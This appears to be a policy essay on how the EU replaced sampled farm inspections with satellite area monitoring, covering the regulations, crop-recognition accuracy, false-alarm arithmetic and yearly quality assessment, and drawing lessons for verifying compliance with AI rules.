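# What the EU's move from farm inspections to satellite monitoring teaches about verifying AI

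## How EU farm checks changed, and why AI verifiers can learn from it

The European Union pays most of its farm support by the hectare, and in return farmers have to use the land in certain ways. For decades, the national authorities that pay out the money checked claims by closely examining a sample of about one farm in twenty. Since 2023, EU law has required every member state to run an area monitoring system (AMS), which assesses all the claimed land through the growing season, mainly with data from the EU's Copernicus Sentinel satellites. People who want to verify compliance with rules on artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar task, with much less experience. They too would have to work out from indirect signals whether somebody kept a rule, in more places than they could ever inspect in person.

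### What the EU pays for and who checks it

The EU supports farmers through the Common Agricultural Policy (CAP). It came into force in 1962 to secure affordable food for Europeans and a fair living for farmers, and protecting the environment and the climate has since become a main aim too, according to the European Space Agency article *Sentinels modernise Europe's agricultural policy* (2018). Some of the money goes on market measures, for instance when prices collapse. Much more goes on direct payments, which support farmers' incomes, and on rural development programmes that countries and regions fit to their own needs. CAP spending in 2018 was about €56 billion, according to *Nutzung neuer Bildgebungstechnologien zur Überwachung der Gemeinsamen Agrarpolitik* (2020), a special report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. Direct payments by area made up €38.1 billion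 of this and area-based rural development €6.5 billion, so nearly four-fifths of the total depended on land area. The biggest single item, €21.5 billion, was basic income support. Another €11.8 billion was a "greening" payment for farming practices that help the climate and the environment. Payments for farming practices are harder to check, because the authority needs to know what the farmer did as well as how much land there is.

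The European Commission, the EU's executive, sets much of the framework, but national or regional bodies called paying agencies check claims and pay farmers. In 2019, 66 of these agencies handled area payments in 27 member states. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2116* (2021), the law behind the AMS, lets an agency delegate any of its tasks except the payment itself. An audit body independent of the agency gives an opinion on its accounts and controls. If the Commission later decides that the checks were too weak, it can make a financial correction, which costs the agency's country money.

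Farmers claim the money through an electronic form with a map, which the agency fills in beforehand with whatever information it already holds. They mark every parcel (a continuous piece of farmland declared in a claim) and state what is growing there. The map is based on a register of farm parcels, which agencies build from aerial and satellite photographs in which one pixel usually covers 25 to 50 centimetres. Agencies compare every claim with the register to catch ineligible land and land claimed twice, so some checking of all claims was in place long before the AMS. But they usually renew the photographs only every three years, and an old photograph can't show whether anyone mowed the meadow this summer.

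### One farm in twenty, mostly from pictures

To learn what farmers had done in the current year, agencies relied on inspections called on-the-spot checks, which covered about 5% of farmers. An inspector visited each selected farm or closely studied images of it, and compared the size of the parcels and the crops on them with the claim. In 2018, agencies chose a small part of the sample at random, between 1% and 1.25% of claimants for many schemes, and picked the rest by risk analysis. Inspectors find more problems on farms that look risky, but results from those farms give a distorted idea of farmers in general. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/746* (2018) justifies the random part as the way to get "a representative error rate".

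In total, there were around 900,000 checks a year, covering about 5% of applicants, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Auditors look at new imaging technologies for monitoring the CAP* (2019), the press release that announced the audit. Direct payments went to 6.4 million farmers in the then 28 member states, according to Trade Magazin's *Utilization of EU measures to stabilize agricultural income is low*, and 5% of that is only about 320,000. The larger figure presumably counts many farms several times, once for each scheme or set of rules. The 2018 regulation did allow agencies to count the same farmer towards several of their quotas.

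Most of these checks began with satellite images rather than a farm visit. From 1992 the Commission developed controls with remote sensing, in which an operator studied very detailed commercial satellite images taken on a few dates in the year (in one example, 15 April, 21 June and 26 August 2016). If the images were inconclusive, an inspector made a quick visit to the parcels in doubt. By the time of the audit, agencies across the EU were making 80% of on-the-spot checks this way, on average. The share was higher in Ireland, where the Irish Farmers Journal reported that the Department of Agriculture would do 90% of its 8,000 land-eligibility inspections by satellite.

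It is only partly true that satellites replaced inspectors. If four-fifths of the 900,000 yearly checks already used images, only about 180,000 began with a farm visit. Image-based on-the-spot checks also continued after satellite monitoring became compulsory. *Controls with Remote Sensing in the CAP2020+* (Åstrand, Devos and Loudjani, 2022) gave guidance to member states that planned to keep using them after 2023. Whether the inspector visited the farm or examined images, each check covered one selected farm at a few moments in the year, and a person decided the outcome.

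### Every parcel, every few days

The Sentinel satellites provided more frequent images. Since March 2017, the two Sentinel-2 satellites, which record visible and infrared light, have delivered a new picture of each place every five days, free of charge. That makes about seventy pictures a year, including cloudy ones, compared with three for the remote-sensing operator in the example above. The Sentinel-1 pair use radar, which passes through cloud. Each Sentinel-2 pixel covers 10 metres, far coarser than the commercial images and too coarse to measure the size of a parcel, which agencies still take from the register. But software can follow a field from sowing to harvest and use the sequence of images to identify the crop and detect events such as ploughing or mowing.

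That made it possible to monitor all claims instead of checking a sample. Devos, Fasbender and colleagues described how this would work in a concept paper for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. Under the old system, an average farmer could expect a check about once in twenty years, and the check ended in one verdict. Under monitoring, the agency keeps a provisional assessment of every parcel and revises it as data arrive, so it can warn a farmer about an unmown meadow while there is still time to mow. This is a bigger change than the switch from visits to images, which had mostly happened already.

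In May 2017 the EU's paying agencies signed the Malta Declaration, an informal agreement asking the Commission to use new technology to simplify the control system. The Commission proposed changes the next month, and its regulation, which took effect on 22 May 2018, let agencies replace on-the-spot checks with "checks by monitoring". Agencies that did so had to regularly and systematically observe every condition that Sentinel satellite data or equivalent data could show, and follow up cases that the data left unresolved. For relevant conditions that satellites could not show, they still had to check 5% of the farmers concerned. They also had to set up a way to send farmers warnings and requests for evidence. Agencies could start with a single scheme and, in the first two years, with part of their territory, as long as the area grew in the second year.

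An Italian agency was the first to use the new monitoring method, in May 2018, in the province of Foggia in Puglia. In 2019, 15 agencies in Belgium, Denmark, Italy, Malta and Spain used it for some of their schemes, and another 13 in eight other countries intended to start in 2020, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Greater use of new imaging technologies needed in agri-monitoring, say EU Auditors* (2020). None of the 15 used it for rural development schemes or for the environmental and climate conditions attached to payments, partly because data from the Sentinel satellites alone cannot show whether farmers meet some of those conditions.

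The method was still new, voluntary and partial when legislators required it in every member state. Under the 2021 regulation, member states had to have an AMS in operation from 1 January 2023. Those with technical difficulties could start with a limited number of payments, but the whole system had to work everywhere by 1 January 2024. The version in force since January 2026 lets each member state choose to do without on-the-spot checks where the AMS monitors the conditions for a payment. This is the closest the law has come to replacing farm inspections with satellite monitoring.

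### What officials hoped to gain

When the 2018 regulation took effect, Phil Hogan, then the EU's agriculture commissioner, justified it in remarks that ESA published. He promised far fewer field inspections, which would remove a "climate of fear" among farmers, and lower costs for the administrations. The new rules allowed physical checks on farms to be replaced completely, EUbusiness (2018) reported. Vladimir Sucha, director-general of the Joint Research Centre, went further at a meeting in Dublin, where Agriland quoted him as saying, "Hopefully, with this technology, we will suppress all audits."

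The European Court of Auditors put more weight on coverage. With monitoring, an agency checks all parcels in a region in the same way and can send its remaining inspectors to the farms where a breach is most likely. Farmers can correct a claim or finish the work before the agency cuts their payment, which prevents some breaches that the agency would previously have punished.

These were still expectations, and the auditors' own survey gives reason for caution about at least two of them. Of the 59 agencies that replied, almost nine in ten rated the risk of too many unclear results as a big or very big problem. The savings depend on how many results are unclear, since an agency that has to follow up a large share of all its parcels may end up with more work than it had when it checked a small sample of farms. The agencies also had more to fear under monitoring, even if farmers had less. They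 had detailed rules for the old checks but no comparable rules for monitoring. Fifty-two of the 59 saw uncertainty about how the Commission would audit the new method as a significant obstacle. They worried that the Commission would question their decisions years later and take money back. Anyone who builds a layered system of verification can expect something similar, because the body in the middle checks others and is also checked itself.

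### Two ways of checking AI by machine

Compute monitoring means checking compliance with AI rules by observing the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Developers train the most capable models on very large numbers of specialised chips, which fill big buildings, draw a lot of electricity and come from a few manufacturers. A government might require developers to report every training run above a certain amount of computation, or two governments might agree to limit such runs. A verifier would then compare the reports with evidence such as chip sales, power use, images of the site or readings from the chips themselves. The data centre corresponds to the field, and the developer's report to the farmer's claim. A satellite can detect mowing, but a data centre can run a forbidden computation instead of a permitted one without any change that a satellite would record.

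In an automated audit, software, often including other AI models, does most of the assessment of an AI system or its developer. It might give a model thousands of test tasks and grade the answers, or look for signs of forbidden behaviour in the records of what a model did for its users. Auditors use software for the same reason paying agencies did. People can read only a small sample of what a widely used model produces. Each judgement covers something smaller than a parcel, perhaps one answer or one logged action, and the rule is often much vaguer than "mow by this date".

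For both of these, the farm case offers evidence that most pilot projects in AI verification cannot. Agencies across 27 countries had to make the method work on ordinary land, with real money depending on the result. The law requires them to test their systems every year and report any deficiencies to the Commission, and outside auditors have also examined the method. There is also a record of people objecting and officials giving way. About two-fifths of the agencies in the auditors' survey thought that the original 2018 rules did not allow pragmatic solutions, and the Commission changed the rules for the 2019 claim year. One such change, in a later text of the article on *Checks by monitoring*, requires agencies to show farmers provisional results for each parcel and let them correct problems before the final report. Legislators then amended the 2021 regulation in 2024 and again in December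 2025, relaxing some of the requirements they had set for 2023.

A large weakness of the comparison is that most farmers are not determined adversaries. The OECD has pointed out that farmers know what they did on their land and may prefer that the administrator not find out, because environmental conditions can be costly to meet. But the sums are modest. The €41 billion a year in direct payments reported by Trade Magazin averages about €6,400 for each of the 6.4 million recipients. Fields can't be moved, and a claimant who wants the money has a good reason to reply when the agency asks for a photograph. Farmers who dislike the monitoring can also choose not to claim, which leaves the agency no payment to verify. By contrast, a company or government that meant to break a limit on AI would do best to declare nothing, and it could afford to hire people to study the monitoring and work around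 it. The farm record is therefore a better guide to honest mistakes, unclear evidence and overloaded offices than to deliberate concealment.

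## Choosing rules a sensor can check and turning images into verdicts

Satellite images can show that a farmer mowed a meadow but not that the farmer sprayed it. Before a paying agency can monitor a scheme, it has to work out which payment rules it can check from the images. The answer affects how many claims the agency checks and whether a farmer may correct a mistake.

### What counts as monitorable

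Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1173* (2022), which contains the detailed rules for the AMS, defines a payment rule (an "eligibility condition" in the legal text) as monitorable when data from the Copernicus Sentinel satellites can show whether the farmer met it. Every member state must include such conditions in its AMS, for all claims under the schemes concerned, and must tell the farmers. The preamble specifies automatic processing of the data, so a condition that only a trained person could judge from the images wouldn't qualify. Ireland alone has 1.1 million declared parcels, according to Agriland's *AMS to monitor ACRES late meadow bonus payment eligibility*. With about seventy optical images of each a year, there would be some 77 million parcel readings.

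The definition sets no numerical threshold for how reliably the data must show compliance, so member states have some room to disagree about borderline conditions. The Commission can at least compare their choices, because the quality assessment reports for 2024 and 2026 must list every condition and the data used to check it.

Agencies may also use other data "with at least equivalent value" to the Sentinel data. Under Article 11, these must be digital, suitable for automatic processing and suitable for judging the condition in question. They must also be systematically available for the farmers or type of land concerned, and must not discriminate. The article lists geotagged photos as qualifying data, but a farmer's handwritten spraying diary wouldn't qualify.

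The Commission originally planned to widen the definition of a monitorable condition from January 2025 to include those that a geotagged photo could show. By 2027, member states would have had to monitor at least 70% of the payment types with conditions that only photos could show. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2024/2202 de la Comisión* (2024), the Spanish text of an amendment, removed both requirements. Member states must now monitor conditions that Sentinel data can show, and may add those that photos or other equivalent data can show.

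Article 10 also requires every AMS to detect three things on each parcel, whatever the scheme: ineligible area, particularly due to permanent structures such as buildings; ineligible land use; and changes between arable land, permanent crops (such as orchards) and permanent grassland. These come before the conditions of any particular payment, since there is little point in checking for mowing where the farmer has built a barn. Agencies also use the findings to update the register of parcels.

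If a condition is monitorable, the agency checks every claim, and the farmer can amend or withdraw the claim until a deadline at least 15 days before the first payment. According to the preamble, an agency that checks everyone doesn't need sanctions as a deterrent. If an inspector finds a breach of a non-monitorable condition, the farmer can no longer amend the claim to remove it. For example, a farmer who forgets to mow can withdraw the meadow from the claim before the deadline. A farmer who sprays where the scheme forbids it will probably escape notice, but can't withdraw the land if an inspector finds the breach. Since 2026 the European Commission has limited the yearly quality assessment of the AMS to monitorable conditions.

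### Rules that pass and rules that fail

Satellites can check a condition most easily when compliance changes the surface of a whole field for days or weeks. *Copernicus for CAP eco-schemes*, a guide from the EU's space programme agency (EUSPA), gives mowing, ploughing, bare soil and changes in crop cover as examples. Satellites can also tell many crops apart because the crops grow on different schedules. Maize and sugar beet both start from nearly bare soil in April and May, but beet then grows fast and levels off, while maize grows steadily into August.

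There is no chance of detecting pesticide or fertiliser sprays with Sentinel data, according to *Technical guidance on the decision to go for substitution of OTSC* (on-the-spot checks), a 2018 Joint Research Centre paper by Devos, Lemoine and colleagues. In 2023 Lithuania's National Paying Agency listed detecting no-till and organic farming among its remaining challenges. Organic farming is hard to detect because much of it consists of things the farmer doesn't do.

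Satellite data can confirm only part of some conditions. An agency may be able to identify wheat from the data but need a scanned seed label to confirm that it is durum wheat. In Ireland, farmers can earn a late-meadow bonus of €50 a hectare if they cut the meadow between 1 July and 31 August and keep animals and machinery off it for at least six weeks beforehand. The cutting shows up clearly in satellite data, but light grazing by a few cattle in June may not.

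Prohibitions are also hard to check because the software often learns from examples. EuroGeographics' *Use of Sentinel images for the new CAP monitoring system* (2023), a set of slides from an EU-funded project, explains that agencies usually train their software on farmers' own declarations. That works well for common crops, since few farmers make false declarations. But there is too little data for rare crops and none for forbidden practices, because nobody declares a field as illegally ploughed. Anyone training software to recognise a forbidden AI training run would have the same problem.

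### From a boundary to a verdict

The Joint Research Centre designed the basic method, and agencies or their contractors build their own versions. The method starts with the outline of the parcel in the farmer's claim, and the software takes the area and type of land from the register. If the outline is wrong, every later step is unreliable. For example, if one registered parcel contains a wheat field and a meadow, the average reading describes neither. When a farmer works several small declared parcels as one field, agencies can merge neighbouring parcels with the same farmer and crop into a single unit, as *Second discussion document on the introduction of monitoring to substitute OTSC* (Devos, Lemoine and colleagues, 2018) suggested.

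Next the software turns each image into a few numbers for the parcel, usually the average of its pixels and how much they vary. For optical images, a common choice is the vegetation index NDVI:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

Green leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared, so dense grass scores around 0.8 and bare soil perhaps 0.2. Software discards readings spoiled by cloud, snow or shadow. Radar supplies a second series of numbers, which depend on the plants' structure and water content and the soil's roughness. The Sentinel-1 satellites produced 120 radar images over known wheat fields in the Netherlands, France and Italy between 1 January and 1 September, about one every two days.

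The software then needs a description of what to look for. The Joint Research Centre uses the word "marker" for a pattern in the readings that shows a state of the land or a change in it. Its settings include the earliest and latest dates, the starting and final values, and how long the change should last. Mowing causes a sharp but shallow drop in NDVI and a quick recovery, while ploughing causes a much deeper drop, after which the index stays low for a while. The sequence of markers expected for a declared use is called a "scenario". For a hay meadow, that means green cover all year with a drop in NDVI after each cut. Agencies have to adjust the dates to the region, because the same crop develops weeks earlier in Italy than in the Netherlands.

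The 2018 papers recommended machine learning mainly to find the right settings from past years' data. Devos and colleagues were cautious about letting neural networks make the current year's decisions, since farmers can follow an explanation based on markers more easily than the output of a "black box". But by 2023, according to EuroGeographics, agencies often used machine learning to infer the crop or activity directly, and people regarded the results as impossible to understand.

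An early test shows how such a model produces verdicts. The *Discussion document on the introduction of monitoring to substitute OTSC* by Devos, Fasbender and colleagues (2017) describes a neural network trained on radar readings from 1,500 parcels of grass or maize, then run on 1,939 others. For each parcel, the network gave a probability for either use, which the team compared with the farmer's declaration. In 1,917 cases, the declared use was probable enough for a green result. Another 20 were too uncertain and were marked yellow. In the last two, the farmer had declared grassland but the network put the probability of maize above 80%, which made them likely reds. The test was easy because there were only two uses to separate and no parcels under 1 hectare.

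Green means that the data confirm compliance, red that they show a breach, and yellow that the result is inconclusive. Each payment has its own result, so a parcel can be green for one and yellow for another. Under the Joint Research Centre's proposal, the agency accepts a claim for ordinary income support if nothing contradicts it by the deadline, but payments for a particular crop or practice need positive evidence. Someone also has to set the probability at which a result counts as conclusive. EuroGeographics found that agencies disclosed very little about these thresholds, and described the choice as apparently difficult and "a bit arbitrary".

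An agency doesn't have to settle every yellow parcel. The 2017 paper gives the example of a farm with ten parcels that had to grow at least three crops under the rules of the time. Four parcels remained unresolved, but the farm passed whatever was growing on them. On the other six alone, the third crop covered 11% of the arable land, above the required 5%, and the second and third crops together covered 35%, above the required 25%.

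For yellows that do affect a payment, Article 10 allows a "cascaded" analysis. The agency checks everybody with cheap Sentinel data, then uses better or additional data for the unclear cases, such as more detailed commercial images, an expert's study of the pictures, a geotagged photo or a seed label. The Joint Research Centre wanted field visits to be the last resort.

### A hay meadow and two cloudy weeks

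Suppose an Irish farmer claims the late-meadow bonus, worth €250, on a square 5-hectare hay meadow. Through June and July the vegetation index stays near 0.8, as it should with uncut grass. The index still hasn't dropped by mid-August, so the software sends the farmer a reminder that the last day for cutting is 31 August.

A clear Sentinel-2 image from 19 August shows long grass. Cloud spoils the images of 24 August, 29 August and 3 September, and the next clear one, from 8 September, shows an index of 0.5. The farmer must have cut the meadow during those twenty days, but twelve of them fall before the deadline and eight after it, so the parcel is yellow on the optical data alone.

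Even in better weather, satellites can only date a cut to the interval between two usable pictures. For a real meadow in the 2017 paper, the two cuts fell between 11 and 19 June and between 26 July and 5 August. If the whole interval lies inside the permitted period, the result can be green, and if it lies wholly outside, the result can be red. If the interval includes the deadline, the pictures can't show whether the cut met the rule. Two cloudy weeks in mid-July would therefore have done this farmer little harm, unless the grass had regrown so much by the next clear day that the software missed the cut.

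Radar works through cloud. Suppose Sentinel-1 passed over on 17, 23 and 29 August and on 4 and 10 September. Software can measure how closely two successive radar images match, which specialists call coherence. Long grass moves and grows, so the images match poorly. After a cut they usually match better. If the match is poor between 23 and 29 August but good between 29 August and 4 September, the grass was probably already short on the 29th, in time for the deadline, and the parcel can turn green.

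If the match improves only between 4 and 10 September, the cut probably happened between 29 August and 4 September. That interval still includes the deadline, so the parcel stays yellow. Rain and wet ground also affect radar, and Devos and colleagues advised agencies to combine several radar measurements.

The agency could then look for a commercial image taken during a break in the cloud. In the Irish scheme it should already have better evidence, because a farmer who claims the bonus has to send a geotagged photo of the mown meadow within five days of the cut, before the grass has grown back much. The department also keeps field inspections for the scheme. The photo dates the cut, but neither it nor the satellite data fully settles whether cattle were on the meadow six weeks earlier.

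### Why small and narrow plots fail

A square field of 5 hectares is easy to monitor because it holds about 500 Sentinel-2 pixels, each 10 metres a side. Pixels on the edge may also contain a hedge, a track or the neighbour's crop, so the usual remedy is to ignore a strip one or two pixels wide inside the boundary. The table shows what remains after removing a 10-metre strip.

| Parcel | Dimensions | Pixels by area | Pixels left without the edge |
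|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ha, square | 224 × 224 m | 500 | about 415 |
| 0.5 ha, square | 71 × 71 m | 50 | about 26 |
| 0.2 ha, square | 45 × 45 m | 20 | about 6 |
| 0.2 ha, narrow | 20 × 100 m | 20 | 0 |

Devos and colleagues assumed that a parcel needs at least 20 to 30 pixels for meaningful markers, and that fewer than five might not give even a rough average, so half a hectare became the usual rule of thumb. The narrow plot has no clean pixels. If the software keeps the edge, most pixels will probably include some of the neighbours' land, unless the plot happens to line up with the pixel grid. The average may then drop when the neighbours mow, even if the claimant doesn't. Even a 5-hectare strip would have no clean pixels if it were only 20 metres wide.

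The 2017 paper found that 67% of all declared parcels in the EU were larger than 0.5 hectares. About 94% had more than five pixels before the trimming, but only 76% did afterwards. Small parcels cover less land than these figures suggest, since areas where they predominate make up perhaps 12% of EU farmland. The burden varies widely between countries. Denmark has about 2.6 million hectares of farmland and, according to its monitoring contractor, DHI, roughly 600,000 fields, so the average field is over 4 hectares. Slovenia's paying agency still needed better ways to assess fragmented parcels under 0.5 hectares, according to the European Space Policy Institute (ESPI).

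Agencies don't agree on how few pixels make a parcel too small to judge automatically. EuroGeographics reported that some countries called a parcel small if it had only one Sentinel-2 pixel, while a project on Sentinel data for the CAP used three and a Joint Research Centre study used eight. A low limit gives more parcels an automatic verdict, but the verdicts on the smallest ones rest on very few pixels. ARC2020, a platform that campaigns on EU farm policy, has warned that pixel data may lead an agency to flag a parcel even though the farmer did nothing wrong.

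Small plots can also decide a whole claim. In one calculation in the 2018 technical guidance, a farm grew wheat on 74.25% of its arable land, just under the 75% limit. It also had four grass parcels, 0.68 hectares in total, that were too small for the satellites to assess. If all four had been wheat, the share would have been 75.53%, breaking the rule. Many other small parcels make no difference to the payment, and Devos and colleagues recommended separating these out first. They advised agencies not to start monitoring with a scheme if the parcels that might still need a visit clearly outnumbered those in the old field checks.

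These problems are worse in mountains, where parcels are often small and there is more cloud. Grass also starts growing later at higher altitudes, so the software must adjust its expected dates. Slopes make it harder to align images with the map. Radar works through cloud, but its signal reaches the ground at an angle, which distorts steep hillsides and can leave some of them in shadow.

### Do the rules end up suiting the sensor?

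An agency with a system like this has a reason to prefer rules that the system can check. The Joint Research Centre gave similar advice from the start. In its 2017 paper, it recommended a "careful implementation of local measures and policy choices", focused on things that monitoring can observe, to reduce the need for extra evidence.

The Commission's later changes to the law are weaker evidence than they may look. In 2022 it tried to fit the data to the rules by requiring photos, so that agencies could monitor more conditions. It dropped the requirement because farmers and governments found the photos burdensome. The European Commission's *The Commission continues to simplify the common agricultural policy for EU farmers* (2024) mentions a survey in which half the applicants who replied weren't using mobile devices to send photos. The amendment narrowed what agencies must monitor but didn't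 change farmers' obligations on the land.

In January 2026 the European Commission removed the requirement to include pesticide use in the claims for certain schemes. Satellites can't detect spraying, but the reason given in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/148* (2026) is that farmers already had to keep the same records under another law. The Irish bonus has features that suit a satellite, including fixed dates and a requirement to mow the whole parcel, but Agriland's report doesn't indicate that the department chose them for that purpose. None of these examples is a documented case of a government rewriting an environmental rule because the sensor couldn't check it.

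Defenders of monitoring can also reply that the old system enforced such rules poorly. An inspector who came in October could hardly tell whether the farmer had mown in June or July, and most farms were not inspected in any given year. According to the 2017 paper, the old method made it impossible to monitor measures with specific dates, such as mowing. Satellites clearly improve enforcement of these rules, and they don't weaken enforcement of spraying rules as long as agencies continue to inspect.

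The pressure on future rules is harder to dismiss, because every condition in a new scheme that satellites can't monitor means either more visits or weaker checks, and farmers have reason to prefer conditions where they can correct a mistake. If ministries respond by designing their schemes around mowing dates and crop cover, there may be little evidence of it, because nobody publishes a list of the rules a ministry decided not to propose. People who write rules for AI face the same choice earlier, since many of those rules don't exist yet. A limit on computing power is attractive partly because a verifier might be able to measure computing power, even though it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

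## Measuring how often the system is wrong

"95% accurate" could mean three things when it describes satellite monitoring. It may be the share of fields on which the software names the right crop, or the share of parcels on which the agency reaches the right verdict about a payment rule. It may also be based on the EU auditors' yearly estimate of how much farm spending broke the payment conditions. One of these figures can look good while another looks bad.

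### Recognising crops

Researchers usually test crop recognition by comparing the software's answers with what farmers declared. Hejmanowska, Kramarczyk and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Crops Classification Using Limited Number of Sentinel-2 and Sentinel-1 Images*, did this for a square of 25 by 25 kilometres near Poznań in Poland, where farmers had declared about 5,500 parcels. They wanted a quick way to screen claims, so they used only a few images. Their software was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. They trained it on 2,190 parcels and tested it on another 2,386. With three optical images and one radar image, overall accuracy was 81% across 15 crops. With a single optical image from late May, it was 79%. When they trained the software on a limited sample of pixels instead of the full training set, accuracy fell to about 50%.

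Another team did better with more images. Hejmanowska and colleagues cite a result of 96.7% for eleven crops in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, from seventy radar images. A Belgian test with eight crops and twelve images reached 82%, about the same as the Polish one.

The Polish test was also easier than an agency's job because the team left out every parcel under 1 hectare and every crop with fewer than five declarations. The software performs worst on small plots and rare crops, and an agency can't leave them out.

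Accuracy figures also depend heavily on the formula used. The Polish test set contained 62 parcels of grass. Software that never answered "grass" would miss all 62 but correctly label the other 2,324 as not grass, so it would score 97% for that crop. Averaging such scores across crops and calling the result "overall accuracy" makes the software look much better than it should. In the Polish data, this made a difference of 25–45% on the test parcels. Anyone comparing published accuracy figures should first check which formula produced them.

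*Integrating Farmer Declarations with Satellite-Derived Crops Classifications*, a newer Joint Research Centre paper by Assouline, Loudjani and colleagues, compared farmers' declarations pixel by pixel with the crop map that the Copernicus programme produces automatically for Europe. The two agreed on 77% of pixels in an area of 304 parcels in the Italian province of Ferrara, and on 90.7% in an area of 292 parcels in Burgundy, France. The paper's conclusion cites an accuracy of 92–94%, which is higher than either result, so the lower figures are safer to use.

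The paper mentions field size as one possible reason for part of the gap between the two regions. Based on the pixel counts, the Italian parcels averaged about 1.3 hectares and the French ones about 5.5. Recognition also varied by crop. The map recognised 99% of the declared maize pixels in Ferrara and 98% of the barley in Burgundy, but only 51% of the soybeans in Ferrara and 71% in Burgundy, and under half of the dry pulses (such as peas and lentils) in Burgundy. A regional average can therefore hide a crop that the software misses about half the time.

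When the map differs from the farmer's declaration, either could be wrong. Of 50 soybean parcels the team examined in Burgundy, 41 matched the map and nine didn't. One large parcel among the nine followed the usual soybean growth curve until July and then developed like maize, so the farmer had probably declared the wrong crop. In another case the map was clearly wrong, because it labelled a plot of 0.1 hectares as potatoes when the potatoes were in the big field next door. In a third parcel, fewer than half of the pixels were classified as any one crop, and the team thought a person should decide. A test that takes declarations as the truth counts all three as errors by the software, so the software's measured accuracy falls even when it detects a false declaration.

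These two studies measure only crop recognition. A mowing rule also sets a deadline, and software that detects every cut may still place some of them on the wrong side of it. A high score for crop recognition is therefore a poor guide to how well a system enforces such a rule.

### From a wrong crop to a wrong verdict

Many recognition errors don't affect any payment. In Ferrara, the map labelled 1,860 pixels of declared wheat as barley. That doesn't change basic income support, which covers both crops, but it would matter for a premium paid only for wheat. An agency can also mark a doubtful parcel as inconclusive instead of guessing. A payment can also be wrong when the recognition is right, for example if the software correctly identifies a hay meadow but fails to notice that the farmer mowed it a week late.

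A wrong verdict is either a false alarm, when the system reports a compliant parcel as non-compliant, or a miss, when it passes a non-compliant one. How often each happens depends on the software and on the base rate, the share of parcels that are non-compliant. If nearly everyone follows a rule, even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because the rate applies to so many compliant parcels.

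Suppose that 2% of a country's 1,000,000 parcels break a rule, and that the system catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 3% of the compliant parcels.

- 20,000 parcels are non-compliant. The system flags 18,000 of them and misses 2,000.
- 980,000 parcels are compliant. The system flags 29,400 of them by mistake.
- In total it flags 47,400 parcels, and 18,000 of those flags, or 38%, are right.

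So a system that catches nine out of ten breaches is wrong about most of the farmers it accuses. Its overall accuracy of 96.9% doesn't show this, and a system that approved every parcel without checking would be 98% accurate.

The next table keeps the same software and changes only the base rate. All figures are again invented.

| Non-compliant parcels | Correct flags | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
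|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 27,000 | 77% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 2,000 | 29,400 | 38% |
| 0.2% | 1,800 | 200 | 29,940 | 6% |

An agency can't know which row applies until it has measured the base rate, which probably differs from rule to rule and can change over time. If warnings persuade farmers to comply, the base rate falls, and a larger share of the remaining flags will be wrong even though the software is as good as before.

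The agency can require stronger evidence before it flags a parcel, but it will usually miss more real breaches as a result. Suppose that a stricter setting cuts the false-alarm rate from 3% to 1% and the share of breaches caught from 90% to 70%. At a base rate of 2%, the system would raise only 9,800 false alarms and 59% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 6,000 breaches instead of 2,000. The better setting depends on what a flag leads to. Many false alarms may be tolerable if a flag leads to a message asking for a photo, but not if it leads straight to a cut in the payment.

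The old sample checks also perform poorly in this comparison. A flawless inspection of a random 5% of the parcels would cover 50,000 and find about 1,000 of the 20,000 breaches. The monitoring system finds eighteen times as many. Inspectors following up its flags would find a breach on 38 of every 100 parcels, compared with two of every 100 chosen at random. In reality agencies picked most of their sample by risk, so they would have found more than 1,000, but only breaches within the sample.

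Random inspection is much better for measuring how common violations are than for catching them. In this example, 50,000 random inspections would estimate the base rate of 2% to within about 0.1 percentage points. Estimating it from the system's flags would give 4.7%, more than twice the true rate.

So far the example has assumed that the system reaches a verdict on every parcel. If 5% of the parcels were inconclusive, the agency would have to follow up on 50,000 parcels, as many as the old inspections covered, in addition to most of the 47,400 flagged ones. The inconclusive parcels would also be spread over many more farms. Suppose the million parcels belong to 100,000 farms with ten parcels each. Under the old method, inspectors would have visited 5,000 farms and checked all ten parcels on each. If the inconclusive parcels were scattered at random, about 40,000 farms would have at least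 one. The number would probably be lower because such parcels are likely to cluster on farms with small plots or under persistent cloud. A follow-up is also often cheaper than a visit.

### How a country tests its own system

Every EU country has to measure its real errors in a yearly quality assessment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149* sets the current rules, which apply from claim year 2026.

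The country first draws a representative sample of parcels, which must cover every area-based payment with at least one monitorable condition. It then rechecks the monitorable conditions for all payments claimed on those parcels, using images from the same calendar year that are good enough to show conclusively what happened on the ground. If the images aren't good enough, someone visits the parcel. If the original verdict relied on geotagged photos, a person can recheck them by eye.

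Next, the country compares the rechecked results with the system's decisions and calculates how many hectares received a wrong decision for each payment. It also counts the parcels that the system found non-compliant and those that still broke a condition after the deadline for changing claims. If the results show deficiencies, the country has to propose remedies. If the system often reaches no conclusion on a condition, the remedies may include field visits, and the following year's report may have to describe the problem in more detail.

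The regulation doesn't say how many hectares of error amount to a deficiency, and it doesn't require a country to publish its results or report misses and false alarms separately. A country that does the recheck will know the direction of each error, since it has both verdicts for every parcel in the sample. The number of flagged parcels and the number still non-compliant after the deadline can't replace separate figures for misses and false alarms, because false flags and farmers' corrections can both make the second number lower.

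The choice of hectares makes more sense given the assessment's purpose. According to the preamble of the original rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172* (2022), the assessment is meant to show whether countries report the correct number of hectares and the correct share of land under each scheme. For that purpose, 10 hectares wrongly approved and 10 hectares wrongly rejected roughly cancel out. But when land is wrongly approved, the EU has paid for something it didn't get, and when land is wrongly rejected, a farmer may lose money they were owed.

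Counting in hectares also gives small parcels little weight. A thousand wrong verdicts on plots of 0.2 hectares add up to 200 hectares, the same as forty on fields of 5 hectares. Since small plots are hard to judge from space, a country with many of them could report a modest error in hectares while making many farmers unhappy.

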